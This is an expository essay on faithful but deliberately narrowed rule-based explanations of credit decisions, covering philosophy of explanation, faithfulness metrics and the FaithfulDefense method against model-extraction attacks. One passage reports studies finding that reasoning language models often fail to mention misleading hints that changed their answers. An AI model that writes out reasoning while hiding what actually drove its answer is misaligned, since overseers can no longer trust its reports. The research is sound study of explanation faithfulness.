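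Beck and colleagues illustrate the difference with six countries. Austria, Czechia and Slovakia are all smaller than 184,000 square kilometres, and Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador are all larger, so area alone separates the Europeans from the South Americans. But this short rule misclassifies Germany and Uruguay. A characteristic rule for Europe adds a median age of at least 36.7 and annual emissions of at least 4.2 tons of carbon dioxide per person. The researchers assign each new country to the continent whose rule it comes closest to meeting, so it doesn't have to meet all three conditions. This classifies Germany, Uruguay, Kosovo and Albania correctly. They add that the longer rule is arguably more interesting, since it shows that the continents differ in more than size.

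They then built two versions of a rule learner and compared them on five datasets. When candidate models scored equally well, one version preferred the smaller model and the other preferred the larger. On complete data, neither version was clearly more accurate. When they deleted 30% of the values from the test cases only, the larger models were much more accurate on two datasets, with 47% against 20% on soybean diseases and 65% against 42% on types of animal. On the other three, the gap was four percentage points or less. The extra conditions served as a fallback when values for the main ones were missing. However, the larger model for mammals also included a useless block of conditions that was true of every animal, and Beck and colleagues accept that characteristic models need pruning to stay readable.

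This is a reasonable case for longer rules, but it doesn't support the narrowed explanation. A learner looking for characteristic rules adds a condition because most members of the class share it, whereas Zhong and colleagues add one that few of the denied applicants share, so that the explanation covers fewer people. Of the 200 people whom the lender denied under R1, only 40 were 20 or younger, so "age at most 20" describes the group poorly. The extra conditions in the experiments were also part of the models and affected their predictions, but the lender's model ignores age.

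### A true guarantee that does not explain

In 1948, decades before anyone explained classifiers this way, the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from a general law and particular facts. The lender's letter fits this pattern. Everyone who has an income below 5K and is at most 20 is refused a loan, and the applicant meets both conditions, so she is refused. The general statement and the facts are true, and the deduction is valid.

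Henry Kyburg objected in 1965 with the example of table salt that dissolves in water after someone casts a dissolving spell on it. All table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the deduction is valid, but nobody would accept the spell as part of the explanation. In *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), Wesley Salmon added the case of John Jones, who takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills do not explain why Jones did.

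Both examples mention the factor that matters, which is that the substance is salt in the first and that Jones is a man in the second. The explanations are flawed because they also include an irrelevant condition. The lender constructs "income below 5K and age at most 20" in the same way.

The rule-splitting argument also works on salt. "All table salt dissolves in water" is equivalent to two laws, one for salt under a spell and one for salt without it. The first law covers the sample exactly. It doesn't follow that the spell helps explain why the salt dissolved, so equivalence isn't enough to make an added condition explanatory. Unlike a chemist, a lender can write age into its program so that the program checks it. But the lender must actually do so, and even then the check wouldn't change the outcome.

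Salmon's remedy was to ask whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome within the group in question. Age does so among the lender's applicants as a whole, since 60% of those aged 20 or under were denied a loan, against 32% of the others. It makes no difference among applicants with incomes below 5K, because the lender denied all of them. Age is therefore more like the birth-control pills than the spell, since the pills greatly affect the chance of pregnancy in the general population but not among men. Salmon recommended explaining an outcome by the broadest group within which no further factor makes a difference. By that standard, "income below 5K" is a better explanation of this denial than its narrowed version.

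### Partial information about a full account

Other philosophers require an explanation to contain less, and their view supports part of what Zhong and colleagues want. Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagined an ideal text that sets out everything relevant to why an event happened, including all the laws and mechanisms. Nobody writes such texts, but in his view a statement explains to the extent that it gives correct information about what the ideal text would contain, so explanations come in degrees.

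David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. An icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver may all be causes of a car crash, and someone who mentions only the tyre has partly explained it. On this view, the lender may tell the 19-year-old about R1 and leave out R2, and "income below 5K" is a genuine though incomplete explanation.

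Lewis's view is more lenient than Definition 1 about omissions. If R2 contributed to the denial, telling the applicant only that she was unemployed would give her true information about what caused the denial. Definition 1 excludes this explanation because unemployment alone does not guarantee denial. But Lewis's view can be stricter about which rule the lender names. A program that checks the rules in order and stops at the first match would find R1 satisfied and never reach R2. R2 would then have played no part in causing the decision, but the lender could still quote it under Definition 1, which requires only that the applicant satisfy the rule.

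Added conditions are a separate matter because the lender has put something in, whereas partial information comes from leaving something out. The narrowed explanation is still true partial information if we read it as a statement about who is refused. It excludes every model that would approve even one low-income applicant aged 20 or under, so it reduces our uncertainty about the lender's rules in the way Railton describes. But if we read it as a statement about which facts led to the refusal, it is correct about income and wrong about age, because the ideal text for this decision would mention age only as part of the applicant's record.

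Someone who receives the narrowed explanation cannot separate its two parts. The explanation would be true whether the lender refused everyone with a low income, everyone aged 20 or under, or only people who met both conditions. Lewis recognised that correct explanatory information can still serve its recipient badly when she cannot separate what she wants from the rest. Railton and Lewis therefore give good support for naming one reason out of several, but they support only the true part of the narrowed explanation.

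### "Because" in the strict sense

Darwiche and Hirth are stricter about partial answers. They reserve "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason, which is then also the complete reason. This usage is practical because changing any one fact in such a reason, and nothing else, reverses the decision. It does sound pedantic, since people often say "because" when giving one cause among several.

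The other 19-year-old from the previous section satisfies only R1. The lender can tell him that it refused the loan because his income is below 5K, and he can rely on the implication that an income of 5K would have got him the loan. If the lender instead says "because your income is below 5K and you are at most 20", the strict reading falsely implies that being 21 would also have got him the loan.

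The decision about the unemployed 19-year-old has two sufficient reasons, so Darwiche and Hirth would allow the lender to say "one reason is". This wording suits "income below 5K" together with the notice that Zhong and colleagues recommend, but not the narrowed version, because that is not a sufficient reason.

They also define statements of the form "the decision would stick even if ... because ...", which describe the complete reason after some of the facts have changed. Two of these are true of her:

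- The lender would refuse her even if she had a job and were over 20, because her income is below 5K.
- The lender would refuse her even if her income were at least 5K, because she is unemployed and her savings are below 5K.

The first statement makes explicit that age does not matter, which the narrowed explanation conceals. Together, the statements also reveal both of her rules, so a lender that wants to protect its model will not volunteer them.

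The lender could, however, keep R1 just as secret without making any claim about reasons. It could say, "We refuse every applicant who has an income below 5K and is 20 or younger." That is true of the model in use and stays true under any equivalent rewriting of the rules, because equivalent models refuse the same applicants. The rule-splitting argument therefore fully supports the statement. Presenting these two conditions as the reason for the refusal requires a further argument, which Zhong and colleagues do not give.

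## How can faithfulness and completeness be measured?

Most tests of an explanation treat it as a statement about who gets which decision and compare it with what the model does. A narrowed explanation is true when read this way, so it tends to score well. Consider three explanations that the lender could send to the unemployed 19-year-old:

- the full rule R1, "income below 5K"
- the narrowed explanation, "income below 5K and age at most 20"
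- a truncated version of R2, "unemployed"

For the truncated explanation, suppose also that 250 of the 1,000 past applicants were unemployed. The lender denied 150 of them under R2 and another 30 who had savings but satisfied R1 or R3. It approved the other 70.

### Precision and coverage

R1 and the narrowed explanation both have a precision of 100%. "Unemployed" has a precision of 180 out of 250, or 72%, far below the 95% that the anchors algorithm usually requires.

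Ribeiro and colleagues put "sufficient" in quotation marks when they call anchors sufficient conditions, because their algorithm estimates precision from samples and can guarantee high precision only with high probability. The algorithm selects the rule with the widest coverage among those that pass the precision threshold, so it would select R1 over the narrowed explanation. But someone who receives a finished explanation and tests only its precision has no reason to prefer one over the other.

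### Consistency with past records

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, start from a complaint that a rejected customer might make. A lender tells her that it denied her credit because her credit history is no longer than 10 years. She then meets someone with a shorter history who got credit. To prevent this, they require three things of an explanation:

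1. Relevance: it applies to the case and gives the decision that the model made.
2. Global consistency: the model made the same decision in every past case that the explanation covers.
3. Interpretability: it has a form that people can understand, such as a short rule.

The second requirement amounts to 100% precision on the lender's records. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from data released by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The explanation covers "all 700 people" with an external risk score below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73. The model predicted a high risk of default for every one of them.

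The method starts with the people who received the opposite decision. For the 19-year-old, these are the 650 approved applicants. Each fact about her rules out some of them. For example, "unemployed" rules out the 580 who had jobs. The program looks for the smallest set of facts that together rule out all 650, called a minimum set cover. "Income below 5K" does this on its own, so the explanation would omit "age at most 20".

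Another version of the method looks for rules with high support, meaning that they cover many past cases. Rudin and Shaposhnik argue that high support gives people more confidence in an explanation and makes the explanation less likely to fit the records by accident. Six years later, Rudin, Zhong and Chen looked for explanations with the lowest coverage because they were trying to protect the model, which was not a goal of the earlier paper.

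Rudin and Shaposhnik also call their rules "summary-explanations" rather than explanations of the model, because a statement about 500 people with short credit histories can be true even if the model doesn't use credit history. Their test would therefore accept "receives the benefit", the correlate from the earlier example that Definition 1 excludes, as well as the narrowed explanation.

### From past records to every possible applicant

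A rule can fit every past record and still fail for the next applicant. The explanation "unemployed" is wrong about 28% of the people it covers. If an auditor checks it against ten unemployed applicants chosen at random, the chance of finding ten denials is 0.72^10, or about 4%, so the auditor will probably catch the error. But an explanation that is wrong about one person in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 such checks.

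If the 700 people in the FICO example were a random sample of everyone the rule could cover, finding no exceptions among them would give 95% confidence that the rule's failure rate is below about 0.43%. But the program had searched those same records for a rule without exceptions, so this calculation is too favourable.

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) uses "data consistency" to mean that a rule agrees with the records, and "global consistency" to mean that it holds for every possible combination of the features it doesn't fix. Checking every combination is usually impractical. In one of the paper's datasets, a typical rule fixes 10 of the 34 features and leaves the other 24 free to vary.

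A program can test an explanation by holding its conditions fixed, varying everything else and looking for a counterexample, which is a case that the model decides differently. With "unemployed" fixed, it could find a person with savings of 50K, an income of 10K and no missed payments, whom the lender would approve. With "income below 5K" fixed, no counterexample exists, and adding the age condition can't create one.

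In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used this search to check two existing methods, anchors and the set-cover method of Rudin and Shaposhnik. One of the models was a decision tree that used 1994 American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each method explained 10,000 of the tree's predictions. About 87.0% of the anchors and 97.4% of the set-cover rules were not globally consistent.

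These failure rates may be too low, because the search can miss counterexamples but the ones it finds are real. However, a single exception is enough to fail a rule, so the rates don't show how often the rules would be wrong about actual people. The exception may also be someone unlikely to exist, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that realistic combinations of features are hard to specify. Neither method came with a guarantee of global consistency in this strict sense.

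A second experiment used 1,000 randomly generated models, each consisting of a single rule, so the researchers knew the correct explanation. They sorted the answers into exact matches, rules with unnecessary conditions, and rules that lacked at least one necessary condition. These groups correspond to full-rule, narrowed and truncated explanations. When the model's rule had two conditions, 61.7% of the anchors and 44.6% of the set-cover rules contained both. When it had six, only 7.8% of the anchors and 1.3% of the set-cover rules contained all of them.

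The two methods also made different errors. Most anchors that contained the whole rule also had extra conditions. The set-cover method added no extra conditions but often left out necessary ones. It looks for the shortest rule that fits the records, and a finite set of records may have no case that shows why a condition is needed. Geng and colleagues built two algorithms of their own around the counterexample search, and both recovered the exact rule every time.

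An owner who can read the model's rules doesn't need this search, because every explanation that is faithful under Definition 1 passes.

### Consistency and sufficiency as probabilities

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, replace the pass-or-fail test with two probabilities. Let f be the model, e(x) the explanation given for case x, and x′ another case drawn at random from the people or things the model will encounter. Then

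consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ )

Consistency is the probability that cases with the same explanation also receive the same decision. Sufficiency is that probability for all the cases the explanation fits, even if they received a different one. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. To measure consistency, we check how often the other photographs explained by "contains a zebra" are also labeled "savannah". To measure sufficiency, we check every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose explanation mentions only a baobab tree. Averaging either probability over all cases gives a score for the whole system of explanations.

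Suppose the lender sends "unemployed" only to the 150 people who satisfy R2. The lender denied all of them, so the explanation has a consistency of 100%. Its sufficiency is only 72%, because sufficiency also counts the 70 approved applicants without jobs. Consistency can't detect any error in the lender's letters, because the lender explains only denials. Even a reason that is true of every applicant, such as "you applied for a loan", would have a consistency of 100%.

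For rules like the lender's, sufficiency is the same as precision, as Dasgupta and colleagues show for anchors. Both therefore depend on who applies. They give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, "unemployed" would have a sufficiency of 100% in a town where no unemployed person had savings of 5K. R1 and its narrowed version would score 100% in any town, because the lender's rule guarantees the outcome.

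Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that nobody can verify a black-box system of explanations from samples unless the explanations repeat or overlap enough to be compared. If the lender gave every applicant her exact record as the reason, an outsider would rarely find a second person to check it against. A narrowed explanation has a milder form of this problem. Among 100 randomly chosen past applicants, about 20 would meet R1's condition, but only four would meet both conditions of the narrowed explanation. An outsider therefore has less evidence for testing the narrowed explanation and also learns less about the model from it.

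### Telling a narrowed explanation from the full rule

The narrowed explanation gets a perfect score on every test that looks only for exceptions, because nobody who meets its conditions gets approved. One such test is the false-positive check that Zhong and colleagues run. To tell the narrowed explanation from R1, a tester has to measure the explanation's coverage or check it for unnecessary conditions.

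Low coverage is a known weakness of rule-based explanations. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) defines such an explanation as a region that contains the case and within which the classification never changes. Coverage is the size of that region. Mullins notes that an explanation with very low coverage may fail when the case changes slightly, or may be irrelevant to the cases that occur in practice. The definition sets no minimum coverage, and adding one would not work with the mathematics, which requires that explanations can be made as small as necessary. Mullins leaves the problem open.

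To test whether an explanation is minimal, a tester removes one condition at a time and searches again for a counterexample. The narrowed explanation fails this test because the tester still finds no counterexample after removing "age at most 20".

Testing for minimality doesn't detect a tightened threshold such as "income at most 4K"; only coverage distinguishes it from R1. The algorithms of Geng and colleagues would give the 19-year-old this explanation, because they take their thresholds from the applicant's record. The researchers acknowledge that this can make an explanation narrower than the model's real rule.

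Another approach is to measure how much an explanation helps someone predict other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a score of this kind for language models:

predictive gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the explanation removes every error, and a negative gain means it misleads the observer. Mayne and colleagues measure gain on cases similar to the one explained, but the lender's 1,000 past applicants can illustrate the calculation. An observer with no explanation does best by guessing that the lender approved everyone, which is right for 650 applicants, or 65%. With R1, she correctly predicts 200 denials and still guesses approval for the others, which raises her accuracy to 85%. The gain is 20 of a possible 35 percentage points, or about 0.57.

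The table shows how the three explanations score.

| Test | R1 | R1 plus "age at most 20" | "Unemployed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, or sufficiency in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Holds for every possible applicant | yes | yes | no |
| Consistency in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Past applicants covered | 200 | 40 | 250 |
| Has no removable condition | yes | no | has no guarantee to preserve |
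| Predictive gain | 57% | 11% | 31% |

The narrowed explanation scores higher on precision, but the truncated one, "unemployed", scores higher on predictive gain. An observer using the truncated explanation wrongly predicts 70 denials but correctly predicts 180, compared with 40 correct predictions using the narrowed explanation. The narrowed explanation is better for an applicant who wants a statement with no exceptions. The truncated one, although false, is more useful to someone who wants a rough idea of how the lender decides.

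### Measuring completeness

None of these tests checks whether the lender has left out other reasons. If the lender deleted R2 from its model, R1 would become the 19-year-old's only reason instead of one of two, but its precision would still be 100% and its coverage would still be 200.

To measure completeness, a tester first needs every sufficient reason for her denial. R1 covers 200 of the 290 denials that fall under her complete reason, or 69%, and the narrowed explanation covers 14%. These percentages mix the two kinds of incompleteness described earlier, so it helps to measure each kind separately. Both explanations give one of her two reasons, but R1 covers everyone to whom that reason applies, while the narrowed explanation covers only a fifth of them. An outsider who has only the letter can't calculate any of these figures.

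A test from research on text classifiers comes close to measuring whether reasons are missing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two scores that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for explanations that select the important words in a text. Let s be the model's score for the decision it made:

sufficiency = s(the full text) − s(the selected words alone)

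comprehensiveness = s(the full text) − s(the text without the selected words)

Ideally, an explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means the selected words are enough to support the decision, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means the decision depended on those words.

To apply these scores to a loan, we set s to 1 for denial and 0 for approval. We replace facts, rather than delete them, using those of an approved applicant who has a job, a good income, ample savings and no missed payments. If we replace everything except the 19-year-old's income, the lender still denies her, so the R1 explanation gets the best possible sufficiency score, 0. If we replace only her income, the lender still denies her under R2, so the explanation gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, also 0. The other 19-year-old has a job and satisfies only R1, so replacing his income leads to approval,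 and the same explanation gets the best comprehensiveness score, 1.

Comprehensiveness can therefore reveal that another reason is missing. It doesn't detect the added age condition, because age never affects the lender's decision and replacing it changes neither score. The applicant's exact record also gets the highest possible score, since replacing everything about her leads to approval. Comprehensiveness thus ranks her exact record above R1, although coverage would rank it far below.

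### Why accepted tests disagree

These results are hard to compare because researchers use the same terms differently. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency concerns one altered case, while Dasgupta and colleagues' concerns everyone who fits the explanation. Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reason must hold for every possible case and include no unnecessary facts. Shanklin and colleagues add that some researchers use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. Under that definition, an explanation could not be faithful but incomplete.

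The disagreement extends beyond terminology, since Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations of the same decision in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features that gives a case a score of 20. One explanation selects features 2 and 3, and the other selects features 3 and 4.

| Features selected | Score with only these kept | Score with these removed |
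|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

The first explanation ranks higher on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 preserve more of the score, while the second ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 reduces it more. Both calculations are correct. The proof also covers a third measure, infidelity, which tests whether the importance assigned to each feature predicts how the score changes. Infidelity can rank explanations differently from either of the other two measures.

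Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because this kind of explanation is ambiguous. A list of important features could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. They describe eight published measures in terms of three choices: which altered cases to compare, what counts as a favourable result, and how to combine the results. They think the explanation's purpose has to justify these choices, and they test this idea on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

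Their analysis covers importance scores and selected features, not rules. A rule is more definite because it states which group it covers and what happens to that group. Even so, the two readings of the narrowed explanation need different tests. Precision tests the claim about whom the lender refuses, and minimality comes closer to testing the claim about which facts mattered.

Research on language models has a similar dispute. These models often write out their apparent reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a common experiment, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and score the chain of thought as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason acknowledge such hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*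 (2026) includes completeness in its definition of faithfulness, so it counts omitting an influence as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a short text can't list every influence, and that a missing hint may be a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures completeness separately from sufficiency and necessity, and classes the unmentioned hint as a failure of completeness. Mayne and colleagues instead measured predictive gain and found gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models, although 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The objection about short texts is reasonable for minor influences but weaker when the hint changed the answer. The model answered differently without the hint, so omitting it is more like telling the 19-year-old "unemployed" without mentioning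 her savings than like giving her R1 without R2.

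## How are the added conditions chosen, and how much do they conceal?

The lender can narrow R1 with any condition that is true of the applicant, but some conditions conceal much more than others. Adding "age at most 20" reduces the number of past applicants the rule covers from 200 to 40, while adding "has a bank account" would probably leave nearly all of them covered. Zhong and colleagues automate the choice with FaithfulDefense, which searches for the added conditions that leave the fewest past cases covered.

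### Keeping the rule and adding to it

The lender needs its model, its past records and a list of every yes-or-no condition it can form from those records, including the many that its rules never use. When it denies an applicant, it picks a rule that she satisfies and keeps all the rule's conditions. It then looks through the list for other conditions that are true of her and adds at most l of them, where l is a number the lender has fixed in advance. Let f_r be the rule, C_q the other conditions that are true of case q, and A the conditions the lender adds. The task is:

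choose A from C_q, with at most l conditions, so that as few past cases as possible meet every condition in f_r and A

Every result is faithful under Definition 1, so the cases that remain in the count are all denials.

Zhong and colleagues first define the task with a limit on the length of the whole explanation and let the lender choose among the rules that the applicant satisfies. The version they solve fixes one rule and limits only the added conditions, so a longer rule allows a longer explanation. With l = 3, an explanation built on R1 can have up to four conditions and one built on R2 up to five. They don't specify which rule to fix when an applicant satisfies several, as the unemployed 19-year-old does. The lender could run the search once from each rule and send whichever result covers fewer people.

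The task doesn't require any past case to remain covered. The applicant is new, so perhaps nobody in the records shared her combination of facts. An explanation that covers no past applicant would be the best possible result of the search.

### Why this is a coverage problem

Zhong and colleagues prove that the task is equivalent to maximum coverage, a well-studied problem. The goal is to pick at most l sets from a collection of overlapping sets so that together they contain as many different elements as possible. A city faces this problem if it can afford l fire stations and wants as many homes as possible to be near one.

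To see the connection, let B be the group of past applicants who satisfy the rule. For R1, B has 200 members.

1. Once the lender adds the conditions in A, the explanation covers only the members of B who meet all of them.
2. The size of B is fixed, so covering as few members as possible is the same as excluding as many as possible.
3. The explanation excludes a member of B if she fails at least one added condition. The excluded people are therefore everyone whom any of the added conditions would exclude on its own.

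The last step is De Morgan's law, by which "not (A and B)" means "not A or not B". If X(c) is the set of people in B who fail condition c, then

number still covered = |B| − |X(c₁) ∪ X(c₂) ∪ … ∪ X(cₗ)|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set and ∪ joins sets without counting anyone twice. The lender wants the joined set to be as large as possible, which is maximum coverage with one set for each condition.

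Rudin and Shaposhnik's set-cover method also chooses conditions based on whom they exclude, but it aims to exclude every approved applicant. In FaithfulDefense, the satisfied rule already excludes every approved applicant, and the lender uses the added conditions to exclude people it denied.

### A worked example

Suppose the unemployed 19-year-old also rents her home and has few accounts. The lender starts from R1, sets l to 2 and considers only three extra conditions. The table shows how many of R1's 200 past applicants each choice would leave.

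| Conditions added to "income below 5K" | Still covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 0 |
| age at most 20 | 40 | 160 |
| few accounts | 50 | 150 |
| renter | 120 | 80 |
| age at most 20, few accounts | 25 | 175 |
| age at most 20, renter | 30 | 170 |
| few accounts, renter | 20 | 180 |

The best pair is "few accounts" and "renter". The lender would tell her it denied her because her income is below 5K, she has few accounts and she rents her home. This explanation covers 20 of the 350 past denials, or 6%, compared with 57% for R1 alone.

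By itself, "age at most 20" excludes more people than either condition in the best pair. But adding either of those conditions to it excludes few more people, because 25 of the 40 young applicants have few accounts and 30 of them rent. For example, "few accounts" would exclude 150 people if the lender added it first, but it excludes only 15 more after the age condition. The more conditions the lender has already added, the fewer additional people any given condition can exclude, a property mathematicians call submodularity, or diminishing returns.

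With three candidates, the lender can try every pair, but real records contain many more. If 100 other conditions are true of an applicant, there are 161,700 ways to choose three of them and about 16 billion ways to choose seven. Maximum coverage is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm finds the best choice quickly on every input when the number of sets and the number of picks can both grow.

### The greedy version and its guarantee

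The fastest version of FaithfulDefense is greedy. At each step, it adds the condition that excludes the most people who are still covered, and it never undoes an earlier choice. In the example, it first adds "age at most 20", which excludes 160 people. It then adds "few accounts", which excludes another 15, rather than "renter", which would exclude another 10. It stops with 25 people still covered, five more than the best pair of conditions would leave.

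A classical theorem limits how badly this can go. For any problem with diminishing returns of this kind, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible total, or about 63%. Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not an explanation. The exact bound depends on the number of picks:

guaranteed share of the best total = 1 − (1 − 1/l)^l

The guaranteed share is 75% for two conditions and 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as l grows. *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* gives 1 − 1/e as the hardness threshold for maximum coverage, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

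The guarantee applies to the number of people excluded, but the lender cares about the number still covered. In the example, the best pair excludes 180 people, so the theorem guarantees that greedy will exclude at least 135. That could leave up to 65 people covered, more than three times the 20 left by the best pair. Greedy actually excluded 175 people, or 97% of the maximum. But if the best pair had left only one person covered, greedy could still have left 50 under the same guarantee.

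The theorem is also limited to one explanation and one set of past records, so it gives no guarantee about how many queries an outsider would need to copy the model.

### The exact version

The second version finds the best choice by integer programming, a standard technique for problems whose variables must be whole numbers. Each condition j that is true of the applicant gets a variable v_j, which is 1 if the lender adds the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Each past applicant i who satisfies the rule gets a variable u_i, which is 1 if the explanation excludes that person. The program is:

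maximise the sum of all u_i

subject to:

- the sum of all v_j is at most l
- for each person i, u_i is at most the sum of v_j over the conditions that i fails

The second constraint lets the program count a person as excluded only if the lender has added a condition that the person fails. For the 19-year-old, the solver would set v to 1 for "few accounts" and "renter", which lets it set u to 1 for 180 people, the most any pair allows.

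Commercial solvers handle programs like this without checking every combination. Zhong and colleagues report that theirs usually finished within seconds, though they set a limit of 180 seconds for the harder cases. They recommend the greedy version when the solver has difficulty.

### Padding an explanation that is already narrow

Sometimes the search runs out of useful conditions before it reaches the limit. If two conditions already exclude every past applicant who could be excluded, adding another can't reduce the count. IP-RA, the third version of the method, takes the exact solution and fills any remaining places with random conditions that are true of the applicant. The greedy version fills its leftover places the same way.

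Padding doesn't change the number of past applicants an explanation covers, but it can conceal more of the model from an outsider who wants to copy it. The outsider can submit invented applications that combine facts in ways no past applicant did. Even if an explanation covers no past applicant, it may fit many possible ones, and each extra condition removes some of them from the group whose outcome the lender has disclosed.

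This protection can lengthen the applicant's explanation with conditions that the lender's program never checked and that conceal nothing about anybody in the lender's records. Because the choice is random, the lender also can't give a reason, even a strategic one, for naming one padding condition over another.

### Repeating an earlier explanation

The lender checks the explanations it has already sent before it builds a new one. If an earlier explanation fits the new applicant, the lender sends it again.

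Suppose the 19-year-old received "income below 5K, few accounts and renter", and a 45-year-old who meets the same conditions then applies. He gets the same explanation, because repeating it discloses nothing that its first recipient didn't already know. Another set of conditions that fits him might cover fewer past applicants, but sending it could disclose something new about the model.

As a result, an applicant's explanation depends on who applied before her. The 45-year-old might have received a different explanation if he had applied first, even though his record and the lender's rules would have been the same. Similarly, an applicant who satisfies both R1 and R2 could receive an explanation based on either rule, depending on which earlier explanation fit.

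### Testing the method against an attacker

Zhong and colleagues tested FaithfulDefense by simulating an attacker who submits applications to a lender and collects the answers, along with an explanation for each denial. The attacker then trains a model on the answers to try to reproduce the lender's decisions.

The experiments used three sets of credit records: the FICO data, a German credit dataset and a loan dataset from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. For each dataset, a decision set was trained on 80% of the records and tested on the rest. The protected rules predicted outcomes about as accurately as two kinds of black box, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees.

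| Dataset | Cases | Features | Accuracy of the protected rules | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 10,459 | 23 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Kaggle loans | 480 | 11 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

These figures support the claim that a lender can use readable rules without losing much accuracy. On the Kaggle loans, though, the gap between the rules and the random forest is only four cases in a test set of 96, so the advantage is less impressive than it looks.

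The attacker could submit 2,000 applications and chose them in one of three ways:

- Random queries: submit new applications that no earlier explanation covers.
- Active learning: use an algorithm that looks for informative applications outside the regions already explained.
- Perturbation: take an earlier application and change one feature so that it just fails a condition in the explanation.

For example, if an explanation includes "income at most $5,000", an attacker who uses perturbation can resubmit the application with an income of $5,001. When an explanation names many features, the attacker starts with those that have appeared most often in earlier explanations. The idea comes from *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an attack that exploits LIME-style explanations. LIME describes a model's behaviour near one case by giving each feature a weight, so an attacker can see which features seem most important.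 Rules have no weights, so the attacker in these experiments counts appearances instead.

Added conditions can mislead this kind of attacker. An attacker who is shown R1 immediately tries a slightly higher income. If the explanation is instead "income below 5K, few accounts and renter", the attacker may first change the number of accounts or the type of housing, which will not affect a decision based on R1. If many explanations mention renting, the attacker will rank it as important even though the lender's model ignores it.

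The attacker also uses the explanations to predict denial for any new case that meets all the conditions of an explanation collected so far. This prediction is always correct because the explanations are faithful. The attacker uses the trained copy only for the remaining cases.

Zhong and colleagues compared FaithfulDefense with four alternatives available to the lender: quoting the satisfied rule exactly, adding l random conditions to it, giving no explanation, and using LIME. They included LIME only with the perturbation strategy, because its explanations don't fit the other two strategies. Adding random conditions is the most useful comparison for judging the search. It also lengthens the explanations, so if FaithfulDefense does better, the reason must be which conditions it adds.

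### How much the explanations covered

The main experiments allowed three added conditions. As the queries accumulated, Zhong and colleagues measured the share of denied test cases that met the conditions of at least one explanation. FaithfulDefense's explanations covered a smaller share than exact rules or randomly extended ones, on all three datasets and with all three ways of choosing queries. The paper plots these results as curves without a table of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

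We should partly expect this result, because FaithfulDefense selects conditions for their low coverage. But the lender selected them using its training records, and the test cases were new. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation chosen because it covered few past applicants also covers few new ones.

In the worked example, a pair of conditions picked at random would leave 25 people on average, the same number as greedy selection, because all three candidate conditions exclude many people. The choice matters more in a real dataset, where some conditions are true of almost everyone and adding one lengthens the explanation without concealing much.

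With limits of five and seven added conditions, every method that lengthened its explanations covered fewer test cases, and FaithfulDefense still covered the fewest. If each added condition excluded half the remaining applicants, three would reduce R1's 200 applicants to 25, and seven would reduce them to one or two. The explanation would then have eight conditions, of which only "income below 5K" affected the decision.

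### How well the attacker copied the model

Coverage is an indirect measure of protection, so Zhong and colleagues also counted how often predictions from the attacker's copy differed from the lender's decisions on the test cases. They retrained the copy after every 50 new queries. In the main experiments, the copy was a single decision tree of depth at most five.

On the FICO and German data, attackers given FaithfulDefense explanations usually made more errors than those given exact or randomly extended rules. The difference was still visible after 2,000 queries. In some experiments, attackers given FaithfulDefense explanations did about as badly as those given no explanations.

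This result is close to what Zhong and colleagues hoped for. Ideally, they write, explanations would provide "little more information than if they were absent", meaning information an attacker can use to copy the model. An applicant can still check whether the stated facts about her are true. However, the result also implies that the explanations did little to help an outsider predict how the lender treats other people.

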